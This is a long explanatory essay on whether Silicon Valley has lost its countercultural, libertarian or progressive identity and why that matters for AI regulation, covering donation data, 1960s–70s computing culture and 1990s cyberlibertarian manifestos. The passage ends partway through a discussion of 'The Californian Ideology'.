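# Has the technology industry lost its countercultural and progressive identity, and what does that change for AI policy?

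## What is claimed, and about whom

Silicon Valley, the part of northern California south of San Francisco, has been a centre of American computing since the 1960s, and several of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now work in or near it. Writers have described the technology industry that grew up there in three ways. Some called it countercultural, an heir of the 1960s youth movements that rejected mainstream American institutions. Some called it libertarian, meaning that its people wanted government to leave individuals and markets alone. Others called it progressive, which in American usage means left of centre on social questions, redistribution and business regulation. Since 2024, when a number of prominent founders and investors openly backed Donald Trump, many writers have argued that the industry has lost whichever of these identities it once had.

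The argument matters for AI policy because the same people and companies want to influence how governments regulate AI. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress.

### Recent versions of the claim

In *'Change the World' idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, Jonathan Weber (2026) mourns a culture he knew as editor of *The Industry Standard*, a San Francisco news magazine of the late-1990s internet boom. He remembers people who believed that the internet would give ordinary users power, and that a company could do good while making money. He calls their shared values the "Burning Man Compact", after the annual festival in the Nevada desert where campers and billionaires build a temporary city together. He describes the industry's politics as "equal parts liberal and libertarian" and says the old ideal was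 "hardly left-wing".

Weber says the compact weakened in the 2010s and ended during the Covid years. Start-ups grew into giants, social media rewarded conflict, and young employees took up social-justice politics while their employers gave in to a growing list of demands. He says it was replaced first by the outlook of the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen that presents free markets and technology as the answer to every problem, and then by a nationalism that favors government support for the industry. As evidence, he cites companies that dropped their diversity commitments after the 2024 election, venture capital flowing into military start-ups, and the entrepreneurs he meets, who seem to him more obsessed with money than ever. He thinks the loss matters because the new creed has been terrible at persuading the public that AI will be good for them.

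The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* is much angrier and focuses on monopoly and money. It argues that an industry that promised to spread power and information now depends on surveillance and market dominance, and that three events completed the change: Lina Khan's appointment in 2021 to head the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law; the release of ChatGPT in 2022; and Trump's election in 2024. It concludes that corporate responsibility cannot replace regulation. But it also quotes Kara Swisher, a journalist who has covered the industry for three decades and doubts the premise: "I never thought they were liberal." She calls those who thought about politics at all "libertarian-light".

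The anthropologist Roberto González also thinks there was less to lose. In *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, written in autumn 2025, he grants the industry's countercultural roots but says that by the end of the twentieth century they had shrunk to relaxed dress codes and company mottoes, while a right-wing strand was already growing around the investment writer George Gilder. In his 2026 lecture *What Happened to Silicon Valley?*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly says little about party allegiance and describes the loss as economic, with companies that once served customers turning to extracting value for shareholders.

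Some people make the opposite criticism. In CalMatters' *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (2026), Dave Vorland, a former Obama and Biden administration official who now works at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, says the industry "didn't suddenly become conservative". He blames the Democrats, who he says began to treat it as an enemy after the 2016 election. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, does think Silicon Valley "lost its way", but by keeping its distance from the US government, according to Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*.

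The claim has three parts: the industry once had a countercultural and progressive identity, it has lost that identity, and the loss matters for policy. Any of them can be false while the others hold. Swisher denies that the industry was ever liberal. Vorland accepts that founders have left the Democrats but denies that their outlook changed. Tech Policy Press' *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well* disputes the loss in its title, which uses a 1995 name for Silicon Valley's blend of hippie style, free markets and faith in technology.

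The answer also depends on which identity a writer means. Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches public policy and communication, titled his essay "Tech bros used to be progressive. What happened?", according to UMass Amherst's *Ethan Zuckerman discusses the rightward political shift of Silicon Valley*. Weber never says tech bros were progressive. A founder who opposed government regulation of the internet in 1996 and opposes regulation of AI in 2026 may have changed parties, but his position on regulation is the same.

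A company facing a costly AI law has a commercial reason to fight it, whatever its founder thinks about gay marriage. Showing that the industry's loss of its progressive identity matters for AI policy therefore requires further evidence, either that political identity predicts what people in the industry want from AI law or that lawmakers treat the industry differently because of the side it seems to be on.

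### Who "the industry" is

Founders start companies and executives run them. Investors, here mostly venture capitalists, own stakes in many young companies at once. One person can be all three. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape before he became an investor, and Elon Musk founds, funds and runs companies at the same time. Companies also act in their own name when they lobby, sign contracts or give money to political committees. Employees far outnumber founders, investors and executives. The residents of Silicon Valley are a different group, which includes teachers and nurses as well as engineers. Most of the election results that journalists quote show how these residents voted.

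Wu (2025), a law professor at Columbia and a critic of the large platforms, called the change "largely top down, driven by a handful of powerful executives". He only suspects that most employees feel otherwise. González goes further, saying that seven in ten of the region's technology workers did not vote for Trump in 2024, but he gives no source. That group also includes workers who did not vote at all or were not eligible to.

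Employees have become quieter. On 30 January 2017, as many as 2,000 Google employees walked out over Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, spoke to the crowd. In *The Thing About Cowardice*, Brock (2026) contrasts that day with the private messages he now gets from people in the industry, who agree with his attacks on Trump and Musk but fear for their jobs or equity if they say so publicly. Mike Brock, who helped build the payment service Cash App, is not a neutral observer, and people who disagree with him have less reason to write to him. Still, if he is even partly right, we can infer little about what employees believe from their silence.

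Weber's essay shows how easily the groups can be confused. It describes the 1990s through young programmers, writers and unknown founders at rooftop parties, but 2026 mostly through a few of the richest men in the country. Part of the contrast may therefore come from comparing different people. Andreessen is the best case for a real conversion, because Weber met him in the mid-1990s and can compare the same man across thirty years.

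### Dates

- **1968:** Stewart Brand publishes the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people leaving mainstream life.
- **December 1972:** Brand writes in *Rolling Stone* that "computers are coming to the people".
- **January 1984:** Apple launches the Macintosh with its "1984" advertisement.
- **1995:** Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron publish "The Californian Ideology".
- **1996:** Congress passes Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what users post.
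- **2009:** The investor Peter Thiel writes that he no longer thinks freedom and democracy compatible.
- **January 2017:** Google employees walk out over the travel ban.
- **2021:** Lina Khan takes over the Federal Trade Commission.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **October 2023:** Andreessen posts the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- **2024:** Musk and Andreessen back Trump, who wins in November.
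- **January 2025:** Musk, Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon sit in front of the incoming cabinet at Trump's inauguration.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress.

### Kinds of evidence

Surveys come closest to measuring belief because researchers can ask about taxes, immigration and regulation separately, as they did in a 2017 survey of technology founders. But their samples are weak because busy and powerful people rarely answer questionnaires. Voting is a firmer commitment than answering a pollster, but the ballot is secret and officials report results by place, so researchers can only guess at the politics of any one occupation from the returns.

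The New Republic counts $3.7 billion in government contracts for Palantir since 2008 and $5.8 billion for Microsoft, most of it from the Defense Department. Presidents of both parties held office in those years, so the contracts are poor evidence of partisanship. They do show that both companies are willing to work for the government, which counts against the idea that the industry stands apart from the state.

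Lobbying totals show how much companies care about Washington, but not what they are asking for. Fortune (2026) reports that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by the reform group Issue One, and that the large companies' spending has nearly doubled since 2020. The $20 million includes spending by both OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers whose people have funded opposite sides of the fight over AI rules.

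People also make claims about themselves, which requires no sacrifice. Passantino (2026), in *Big Tech's Left Turn*, counted eight times that Karp used "progressive" to describe himself or his company in one interview the week after the Democrats won. In the spring Karp had told the broadcaster CNBC, cheerfully in Passantino's account, that his company's AI would reduce the power of "highly educated, often female voters, who vote mostly Democrat". Statements like these are decent evidence of what an executive thinks his audience wants to hear, but statements that require some sacrifice from him are better evidence of what he believes.

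### Donors and dollars

Arguments about the industry's politics rely heavily on donations, because donations cost money and the donors' names are public. A campaign must identify everyone who gives it more than $200 in an election cycle and must ask them for their occupation and employer, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions to spend on elections but may not give to candidates or parties, according to the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* page. Super PACs must also name their donors, although the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that the original source of the money can stay hidden.

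Suppose 1,000 employees of a company each give $300, 900 of them to Democrats and 100 to Republicans, and one investor in the company gives $25 million to a Republican super PAC.

| | Donors | Dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic | 900 | $270,000 |
| Republican | 101 | $25,030,000 |
| Democratic share | about 90% | about 1% |

Both percentages are correct. Counting donors is the better guide to what people at the company think, or at least those who care enough to give, while counting dollars better indicates whose money politicians will notice. If each employee gave $150 instead, the campaigns would no longer have to name any of them, and a researcher who read the campaigns' and the super PAC's reports might find only one donor, the investor. Gifts made through an online platform registered as a political committee are an exception, because the platform must disclose them whatever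 their size.

OpenAI resembles the hypothetical company. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 162 donations by OpenAI employees in federal records, worth a little over $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has spent millions against Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law. The records also contain mistakes, such as one person who was listed under OpenAI for $17,500 in gifts after leaving for Anthropic.

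Small groups can dominate employee donations as well. Anthropic's employees had given more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, but Transformer's reported average implies only about 70 donors, and the top three gave nearly a third of the total. Federal law caps gifts to a candidate at $3,500 per election, so even these donors had to spread their money over many campaigns, and a $25 million gift has to go to something like a super PAC.

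The most quoted figure for the industry as a whole comes from *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Rick Claypool added up $764.5 million in political spending by technology executives and investors during the 2024 election cycle and most of 2025, some of it only pledged, and found that 74% favoured Republicans. Musk accounts for 46% of the total. Without him, the Republican share falls to about 52%. Without Jeffrey and Janine Yass as well, who are on the list because of a stake in TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, the rest is split roughly equally among Republican, Democratic, and bipartisan or single-issue spending. Claypool's list of donors has six Republican entries, five Democratic and two that are neither.

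Claypool's figure covers only thirteen entries on a list of very rich donors. The New Republic compares it with the 98% of the industry's donations that went to Democrats in 2020, which makes Democratic support appear to have collapsed. Unless the 98% covers the same sort of people, the difference reflects both a change in political views and a change in who is counted. The 2026 totals will have the same problem because, according to Passantino, Musk put nearly half a billion dollars into the midterms.

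## Countercultural: what computing took from the 1960s

In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at the University of California, Berkeley, punched the word "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them around their necks. They feared that the country's leaders saw them only as data. Thirty years later, writers were promising that computers would flatten hierarchies and set individuals free. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Fred Turner, who teaches communication at Stanford, asks how the meaning of computers was reversed. Later writers on the industry's hippie roots, including González, draw on his answer.

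### Politics or communes

*Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005) describes two overlapping movements that young Americans, most of them white, middle-class college students, built in the late 1960s against the bureaucracies they blamed for the cold war and Vietnam. One of them, the New Left, grew out of the civil rights campaigns in the South and the protests at Berkeley. Its members wanted to change what government did, so they wrote statements, formed parties, chose leaders and held news conferences, as political movements usually do.

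The other movement drew on beat poetry, Zen Buddhism and psychedelic drugs, and people at the time often used the word "counterculture" only for it. Many of its members had given up on politics. They thought that society would change when individuals changed their consciousness, or how they experienced themselves and other people, and that they should start by building new communities away from existing society. Turner calls them the New Communalists. Americans founded a little over 600 communes in the two centuries before 1965, and somewhere between 2,000 and 6,000 in the next seven years. A co-founder of Drop City, an early commune in Colorado, said that it had "no political structure" and that "the cosmic forces" took care of things.

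The New Communalists hated the mainframe computer and the missile, but they liked tools that one person or a small group could handle. Turner lists axes, hoes, amplifiers, slide projectors and LSD. They also read Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. They came to see the world through books like his as a single system of information, which was comforting to people who had grown up expecting a nuclear war.

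If Turner is right about which movement reached computing, the industry's countercultural ancestors were the people who had stopped going to marches.

### From the *Catalog* to the WELL

Stewart Brand did more than anyone else to bring the New Communalists and the engineers together. He had studied at Stanford and joined the Merry Pranksters, a travelling band of LSD enthusiasts. In 1966 he helped stage the Trips Festival, a psychedelic event in San Francisco. Two years later he noticed that his friends were leaving the city for communes. He had just inherited $100,000 in stock, and he began to imagine something like the outdoor supplier L.L.Bean's mail-order catalogue, but for people "starting their own civilization".

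Turner reports that the first *Whole Earth Catalog* had 61 pages and 133 items, including a one-man sawmill, books by the designer Buckminster Fuller and a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator priced at $4,900. Brand did not sell the items himself, but each entry gave a short review, a price and where to buy the item. Readers also wrote reviews, for $10 apiece. Through these, people on remote communes found out about one another, and later about the scientists and engineers who had begun to write in. Within four years the *Catalog* had grown past 400 pages and sold more than 1.5 million copies.

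Brand printed a statement of purpose inside the cover of every edition of the *Catalog*. In it he complained of the remote power of government, big business, formal education and the church, and welcomed a new "intimate, personal power" in the hands of individuals. Because he criticized big business as well as government, the early *Catalog* shouldn't be read as a free-market tract, although he did recommend *The Wall Street Journal*. By 1972 he also admired computers, and he wrote in *Rolling Stone* that their arrival among ordinary people was good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics".

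Eight months after that article, on 8 August 1973, a small group in Berkeley put a terminal in a record shop that the student government had founded. They called the project Community Memory, and Doub's *Community Memory* (2016) describes it as the first public bulletin board to run on a computer. The terminal was a Teletype, a noisy printing keyboard, inside a foam-lined cardboard box. A visitor could type any word, which went over a telephone line to a donated mainframe in San Francisco. The Teletype then printed the first line of each message that earlier visitors had filed under that word, and the visitor could print a message in full or add a new one.

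Lee Felsenstein, an engineer in the group, had expected people to approach the machine with fear or hostility, but only one did. Most asked if they could use it. In *Community Memory*, Felsenstein says a colleague had predicted that people would post about jobs, cars and housing. They also posted poems, jokes and notices for musicians. When someone asked where to find good bagels, one reply gave the phone number of a former bagel maker who would teach people to make their own. This delighted Felsenstein, because the social critic Ivan Illich had suggested that computers could match people who wanted to learn something with people who could teach it. Felsenstein admits that nobody called the bagel maker to ask whether he had taught anyone.

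Community Memory doesn't fit neatly into Turner's division, because its founders came from the political side. Doub writes that all of them had taken some part in the Free Speech Movement, the protests against the war in Southeast Asia or the wider counterculture. Their partner was Resource One, a nonprofit started by three computer science students who had dropped out of Berkeley to give anti-war groups access to computers. Common topics on the terminals included politics and women's advocacy groups.

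The Homebrew Computer Club began on 5 March 1975, when about thirty people met in a garage in Menlo Park to look at an Altair 8800, one of the first computers that hobbyists could buy as a kit. The organisers were Gordon French, a contract programmer, and Fred Moore, a pacifist who had gone on hunger strike in 1959 against compulsory officer training at Berkeley. Members came to swap parts, advice and gossip. Steve Wozniak worked on the first Apple computer at the meetings, with a lot of help from other members, and his friend Steve Jobs came at least twice and ran around the hall trying to listen to every conversation at once, according to Felsenstein, who chaired the meetings by then (*Homebrew Computer Club*).

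Moore tried to interest the club's members in helping disabled people and protesting against nuclear weapons, but most of them went on talking about hardware. *The Hobby Computer Culture* (2025), a history of the first personal computer users, describes their politics as one "of independence, not social justice". *Imagining the Personal Computer*, Petrick's study of what members wrote between 1975 and 1977, finds ideals of open information and wide access to computers alongside ambitions to sell the machines, and at that stage a member could easily hold both.

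In 1985 Brand started the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or WELL, a system on which people with a computer and a modem could hold written conversations. Larry Brilliant, who had once lived on a commune and now ran a company selling conferencing systems, provided the machine and the software. Brand brought in the users, including readers of the *Catalog*, programmers, Grateful Dead fans and many journalists. The journalists got free accounts, and everyone else paid an eight-dollar subscription plus two dollars an hour, when rival services charged about $25 an hour.

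Three of the WELL's early managers had lived on The Farm, a commune in Tennessee, and they ran the system as lightly as they could. In its first six years they removed a member only three times, and each time they let the person back. Members who disliked someone's messages could hide them only on their own screens. The writer Howard Rheingold joined in 1985 and spent so much time there that it caused fights at home. His wife compared it to their old college, where "a bunch of intelligent misfits have found each other".

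The WELL was also a good place to look for work. People in the Bay Area's computer industries stayed in a job for only two or three years on average in the early 1980s, so they needed to know who was hiring and who was good. A freelancer who was funny in a discussion about music might get a commission from an editor who was reading it. In Turner's account, members used their exchanges to get by in an ordinary job market, but still described them in the language of the communes, as gifts to a community. He thinks most members had several motives at once, and doesn't accuse them of hypocrisy.

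### What carried over, and what did not

Computing took from the New Communalists the belief that a machine could be a personal tool for learning, making things and finding like-minded people. Jim Warren, who edited the hobbyist magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, wrote in the 1970s that giving the public the computing power of governments and large corporations had "tremendous democratizing potential".

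Computing also inherited the counterculture's dislike of hierarchy and suspicion of bureaucracy. The WELL's founders made self-governance a design goal. Dave Bunnell, the editor of *Personal Computing*, told his readers in 1977 that the computer was their "equalizer" against impersonal institutions and regulations, and apologetically compared it to a handgun.

Computing took little from the organised politics of the 1960s. Some scholars have traced the internet's culture of sharing among equals to the New Left, but Turner thinks they have misidentified its origin. The New Left believed that a better society required parties and political struggle, while readers of the *Catalog* believed it required stepping outside politics and turning to information, technology and commerce.

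The hobbyists paid little attention to who was left out. When the magazine *BYTE* surveyed personal computer owners in late 1976, 99% were men and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, according to *The Hobby Computer Culture*. Their median income was $20,000, or about $123,000 in 2025 money. This is unsurprising for an expensive technical hobby in 1976, but it means that "the people" in the phrase "computers are coming to the people" were a rather small group.

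In *Don't Be Evil*, a 2017 interview with the magazine *Logic*, Turner says that many of the communes were among the most racially segregated and authoritarian places he has ever looked at, with charismatic men in charge and women in the back doing the work. He thinks this happened because members disliked rules. A group without explicit rules still has to decide who gets what, and whoever has the most charm or confidence ends up deciding. The Farm commune gave up its communal economy in 1983, partly because of debt and partly because members had tired of their founder Stephen Gaskin's authority.

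Homebrew had a milder case of the same thing. Some members set up a nonprofit corporation for the club, and people at the meeting got excited about having something to control. Felsenstein told them that it was his meeting and he could take it anywhere he wanted. He tells the story somewhat at his own expense, and nobody seems to have suffered, but a club with elected officers could have overruled him.

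Community Memory did better on all of this. One of its founders, Jude Milhon, was a woman, and its library had books on women and computers and on working collectively. But it was a civic project with no plan to make money, and it closed in 1992. Apple, by contrast, came out of the club whose members had ignored Fred Moore.

### Who paid for it

The usual objection to this history is that it leaves out how the industry was funded. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002) examines Silicon Valley's leading makers of microwave electronics, missiles, satellites and semiconductors, and concludes that military contracts launched and sustained some of the region's core industries. It challenges the popular view that inventors and venture capitalists built Silicon Valley without government involvement.

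Silicon Valley's military work began well before San Francisco's hippie movement. *How the Department of Defense Bankrolled Silicon Valley* (RealClearBooks, 2019), a review of a history by Margaret O'Mara, reports that after the Second World War Fred Terman, an electrical engineer who became Stanford's provost, built up science and engineering so that the university could win federal defence money. *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part 13* (Blank, 2010) reports that in 1956 Hewlett-Packard was the valley's largest electronics employer, with 900 staff, and that start-ups from a Stanford laboratory were selling electronic warfare systems to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

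That same year the aircraft maker Lockheed moved its missile division to Sunnyvale, where it built Polaris, the first nuclear missile that a submarine could launch. Nine years later the division had 28,000 employees, according to California Local's *California Defense Contracting*. By comparison, the auditorium where Homebrew later met had 274 seats.

Personal computing also had ties to the federal government. Much of it grew out of local research funded by NASA and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Valley*. The auditorium where Homebrew met belonged to a federal physics laboratory, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. In *Len Shustek on the Homebrew Computer Club*, Shustek recalls that he worked there and helped to arrange the room. Gordon French gave up chairing the club because he had taken a six-month contract to write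 programs for the Social Security Administration.

Most of the engineers weren't hippies either. Felsenstein remembers Homebrew as a fair cross-section of the valley's technical workers, from buttoned-up radio amateurs to "relatively few acid heads and psychedelic rangers". After the radio amateurs, the largest group he could identify was medical doctors. The president of the club's corporation was a dignified older aerospace engineer, whom Felsenstein says he thinks of whenever a writer calls Homebrew a gathering of hippies. His account is persuasive because he came to computing from the counterculture and put the word in the title of his memoir, so he has little reason to play it down.

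A Los Angeles computer club claimed about 8,000 members across its chapters, and one in New Jersey grew to 1,600. Hippies are even harder to find among the hobbyists outside California. *BYTE*, the most successful of the magazines, came from a small town in New Hampshire, and its founding editor, Carl Helmers, was an avid fan of Ayn Rand, whose novels portray capitalists as heroes.

Turner can accept nearly all of this, because his argument is about what people thought computers were for. He points out that fitting on a desk doesn't make a computer "personal", since an employer can use the same machine to tie a worker more closely to the office. The public had to learn to see it as an instrument of freedom, and he thinks Brand's circle taught them to. He also argues that the counterculture and the military were always closer than the legend suggests. Engineers and soldiers in wartime and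 cold war laboratories had worked in informal teams across disciplines, and the New Communalists admired the ideas that came out of those laboratories. On this view, part of the movement had embraced the technology of business and the defence establishment from the start, so it was never an innocent movement that they captured.

The reply works well for the people it describes. Turner interviewed Brand, Rheingold and a dozen other central contributors and read the archives of the *Catalog* and the WELL. He shows in detail how their way of talking about computers got into the press, helped by the free accounts for journalists. But his subjects were writers, editors and organisers who were good at describing themselves, and we cannot learn from them what an engineer at Lockheed believed.

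Computers might have acquired much the same meaning without the counterculture. Hobbyists all over the country told a story about seizing the computer from a "priesthood" of technicians, and in *BYTE* Helmers compared the change to the Renaissance. Anyone who had waited in line for time on a company mainframe could resent the people who ran it, whatever they thought of the counterculture. *The Hobby Computer Culture* treats the story as partly a myth, because most buyers of the Altair had already used smaller, interactive computers. But the priesthood image came from *Computer Lib*, a 1974 book by Ted Nelson whose title echoes the liberation movements of the time. So the language of the 1960s did spread far beyond San Francisco, even to people who had no interest in communes.

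"Countercultural" therefore describes the people who explained the industry to the public, and some of its founders, much better than the workforce. The Computer History Museum says that many engineers "dabbled" in the counterculture, which seems roughly right.

### Was it progressive?

In 1968 distrust of the American government was easy to mistake for a left-wing program, because the government was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam and the people who refused to go were mostly on the left. Some New Communalists also practised a kind of redistribution. Members of The Farm pooled all their property until 1983. In 1974 they set up an aid organisation, Plenty, that ran health and development projects in Guatemala, Lesotho and the South Bronx.

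But this was sharing among volunteers. Progressives want redistribution and regulation, which require laws and officials to enforce them. The New Communalists distrusted big business, but they also distrusted government, the only institution large enough to restrain it. Turner says in *Don't Be Evil* that a group that abandons formal politics loses the means to bargain openly over who gets what. He writes as an advocate who wants people on the left to build institutions, and a veteran of the communes might fairly reply that the institutions of 1968 had not earned much loyalty. That reply defends the decision to leave politics, but it does not make the decision progressive.

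Felsenstein, Milhon and Moore had a better claim to the word, and they were present when personal computing began, but the industry did not adopt their politics. Most of it inherited a taste for personal tools and a dislike of being managed, which people of very different politics could share. Turner finds the New Communalists' vision "quite congenial" to the Republicans who took Congress in the 1990s. If the technology industry ever favored redistribution or the regulation of business, it probably did not get those views from the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

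## Libertarian: the 1990s case for keeping government away

By the mid-1990s a loose group of writers, investors and activists had turned the hobbyists' dislike of being managed into an argument about law. They believed that networked computing frees individuals and that governments should therefore leave it alone. Scholars call this view cyberlibertarianism. Its case for keeping government away holds only if the prediction that networked computing will free individuals is right.

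Cyberlibertarianism differed from the counterculture, though people often confuse the two. The New Communalists distrusted both big business and government and wanted to live apart from them, while a cyberlibertarian could be happy with corporations and have no interest in communes. George Gilder, one of cyberlibertarianism's main authors, was a devout Christian who had made his name attacking feminism.

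Whereas libertarian political philosophy starts from individual rights and applies them to everything, including farm subsidies, drug laws and modems, cyberlibertarians start from the technology and may hold ordinary opinions on other subjects. Richard Barbrook, a British academic, knew many of the people who brought the internet to London in the 1990s. In *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), an interview, he recalls that they voted Labour and opposed privatising the health service. When they discussed the internet, though, they repeated free-market arguments from *Wired*, the San Francisco technology magazine.

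A company can want fewer rules without having a theory of government. One way to find out whether its leaders have one is to see what they do when the government offers them something. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, worked with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on petitions asking business leaders to refuse corporate welfare, according to *Cyberselfish* (Borsook, 2001), the text of a talk at Yale. Paulina Borsook, an early contributor to *Wired*, had also heard that people grumbled about the threat of government on conference calls with the head of Cisco, a network equipment maker whose main customer in its early days was the federal government.

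### Two manifestos

In August 1994, three months before Republicans won both houses of Congress, a Washington think tank called the Progress & Freedom Foundation published *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divide history into three waves, an idea that their co-author, the futurist Alvin Toffler, had popularized. In their account, wealth came first from land and then from factories, which needed standard products and large bureaucracies. Now it comes from knowledge, which people can copy at almost no cost and tailor to a single customer. They think a society built on knowledge is too complex for any central planner to manage.

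Their practical proposals deal more with telephones and cable television than with the internet, which then linked about 2.2 million computers. Governments had traditionally treated a telephone company as a natural monopoly. The company accepted price controls, and in return the state kept competitors out. By 1994 wireless and cable companies could offer telephone service too, so the authors argue that the old rules protect the monopolist and keep new technology off the market. They want Congress to replace those rules with antitrust law, which punishes companies for suppressing competition but lets anyone enter the market.

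They care most about competition between technologies. They write that it produced the car, where ordinary competition might have produced faster horses. Their main example is IBM, which had more than half of the world computer market in 1980 and then lost ground to start-ups selling personal computers, while the government paid little attention.

Dyson and colleagues expect the government to shrink by perhaps half, but they still want it to enforce antitrust law, define property rights in cyberspace and let computer companies write off their equipment faster for tax. Although they favor competition, they also want regulators to let telephone and cable companies combine their networks, because they think a shared network would reach poorer households sooner. Carol, in *Save the Wave*, an open letter to "cyber-intellectuals", called this position "Libertarian-Lite", which is close to Kara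 Swisher's description of the industry thirty years later.

The second manifesto, John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), is shorter and much better known. Barlow had written lyrics for the Grateful Dead and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group for computer users. He also told Barbrook that he had once managed an election campaign for Dick Cheney, later a Republican vice president. Barlow was in Davos, Switzerland, on 8 February 1996 when President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that restricted speech online. He replied in the *Declaration* by telling the "Governments of the Industrial World" that they were not welcome in cyberspace and had no sovereignty there.

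He argues that governments need the consent of the governed, which nobody online had given. He says cyberspace lies outside every border, and that nobody can keep order there by force because it contains no bodies. In his account, its users already have their own unwritten codes and will deal with any real wrongs themselves, and anyone may enter, whatever their race, wealth or inherited social rank.

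Most of this argument depends on the claim about bodies, and Barlow concedes much of that claim near the end, where he says that people online still consent to government rule over their bodies. A government can therefore enforce its rules online fairly well by arresting the people who break them. Barlow seems to have mellowed by 2004, when he said of the essay's optimism that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015). Boing Boing (2016) noted that the Declaration survived after twenty years both as an inspiration and as a straw man.

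The two manifestos disagree about property. Dyson and colleagues say that defining property rights in cyberspace is perhaps the government's most urgent task in information policy, although they doubt that copyright will last in its old form. Barlow tells governments that their legal concepts of property do not apply online, and he mocks the "obsolete information industries" that want laws to let them own speech. Because a software company's income depended on copyright, it could base its lobbying on the Magna Carta more easily than on the Declaration.

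### Encryption, indecency and Section 230

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Dyson and colleagues described it as a demand to look inside every computer. They exaggerated, since the chip was for telephones and officially voluntary, but officials did want a guaranteed way into private conversations. Civil-liberties groups and computer companies objected, and the plan failed.

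Federal export rules also treated strong encryption as a weapon. Netscape had to give foreign customers a browser with weaker encryption than the American version. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help, and the next year a federal judge agreed that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. The government relaxed the rules in 2000.

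The speech restrictions that angered Barlow came from the Communications Decency Act, part of the 1996 telecommunications law. The act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to post "patently offensive" material where they could see it. Barlow's covering letter warned of a $250,000 penalty for swearing online. The law was narrower, but few websites could check a visitor's age, so the safest course was to treat every reader as a child. The American Civil Liberties Union sued with EFF and other groups, and the American Library Association brought a second case with partners including Microsoft, Apple and America Online. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules.

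Section 230, which Barlow did not mention, was part of the same law and survived. It addressed two court rulings that had put online services in more legal danger if they screened users' posts than if they did not. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on its service because it did not review what appeared there. In 1995 a New York court ruled that an investment firm could sue CompuServe's rival Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post because Prodigy did screen its message boards.

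Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write, and a service that removes material in good faith keeps its protection. If a user falsely claims that a restaurant poisoned its customers, the restaurant can sue the user but not the website. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that this holds even if the website knew about the complaint. A newspaper that printed the same claim as a reader's letter could have to pay damages. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright, but it spared companies a legal risk that grows with every user, and review sites and social networks developed under it.

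Congress wrote this libertarian view into Section 230, which declares a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". But the law is itself a government intervention, because it overrides state defamation law for the benefit of one industry. A strict libertarian could object that the restaurant has lost a remedy for a real injury.

These fights show why it is hard to infer anyone's philosophy from the laws they opposed. The civil-liberties groups objected to the indecency rules because they restricted speech. America Online shared that objection, but it also faced criminal liability for what its customers typed. The librarians, many of whom worked for local governments, did not oppose government in general. In the encryption case, officials could have let companies export strong products while still making academics ask permission to publish, which would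 have given Netscape what it needed without helping Bernstein.

The allies disagreed over who should control the coming broadband networks. Mitch Kapor, who founded EFF with Barlow, and his colleague Jerry Berman wanted a network "properly constructed and regulated" so that anyone could publish on it. Dyson and colleagues quote them politely, then ask whether this would harm the rights of people who were building closed networks. Dyson and colleagues had sided with EFF against the Clipper chip, but they mostly wanted the government to remove barriers, while Kapor was willing to use regulation to keep networks open. So even EFF, the organisation most closely associated with cyberlibertarianism, had a founder who wanted the state involved when private owners threatened free speech.

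### The Californian Ideology

In *The Californian Ideology*, the most famous attack on the creed, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), writing from London, tried to explain how hippies and Reagan Republicans had come to agree. That agreement would have seemed unlikely in 1969. A longer version of the essay describes how, on 15 May that year, Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters in People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment.

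Barbrook and Cameron think technology brought the two sides together. Radicals had learned from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan that electronic media would overthrow big business and big government, and they looked forward to an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak. Conservatives such as Toffler adopted the prediction but expected an electronic marketplace. Since each group thought the technology would bring the future it wanted, nobody had to choose between the agora and the marketplace. Both groups also disliked the state, radicals because it funded the military and conservatives because it interfered with business.

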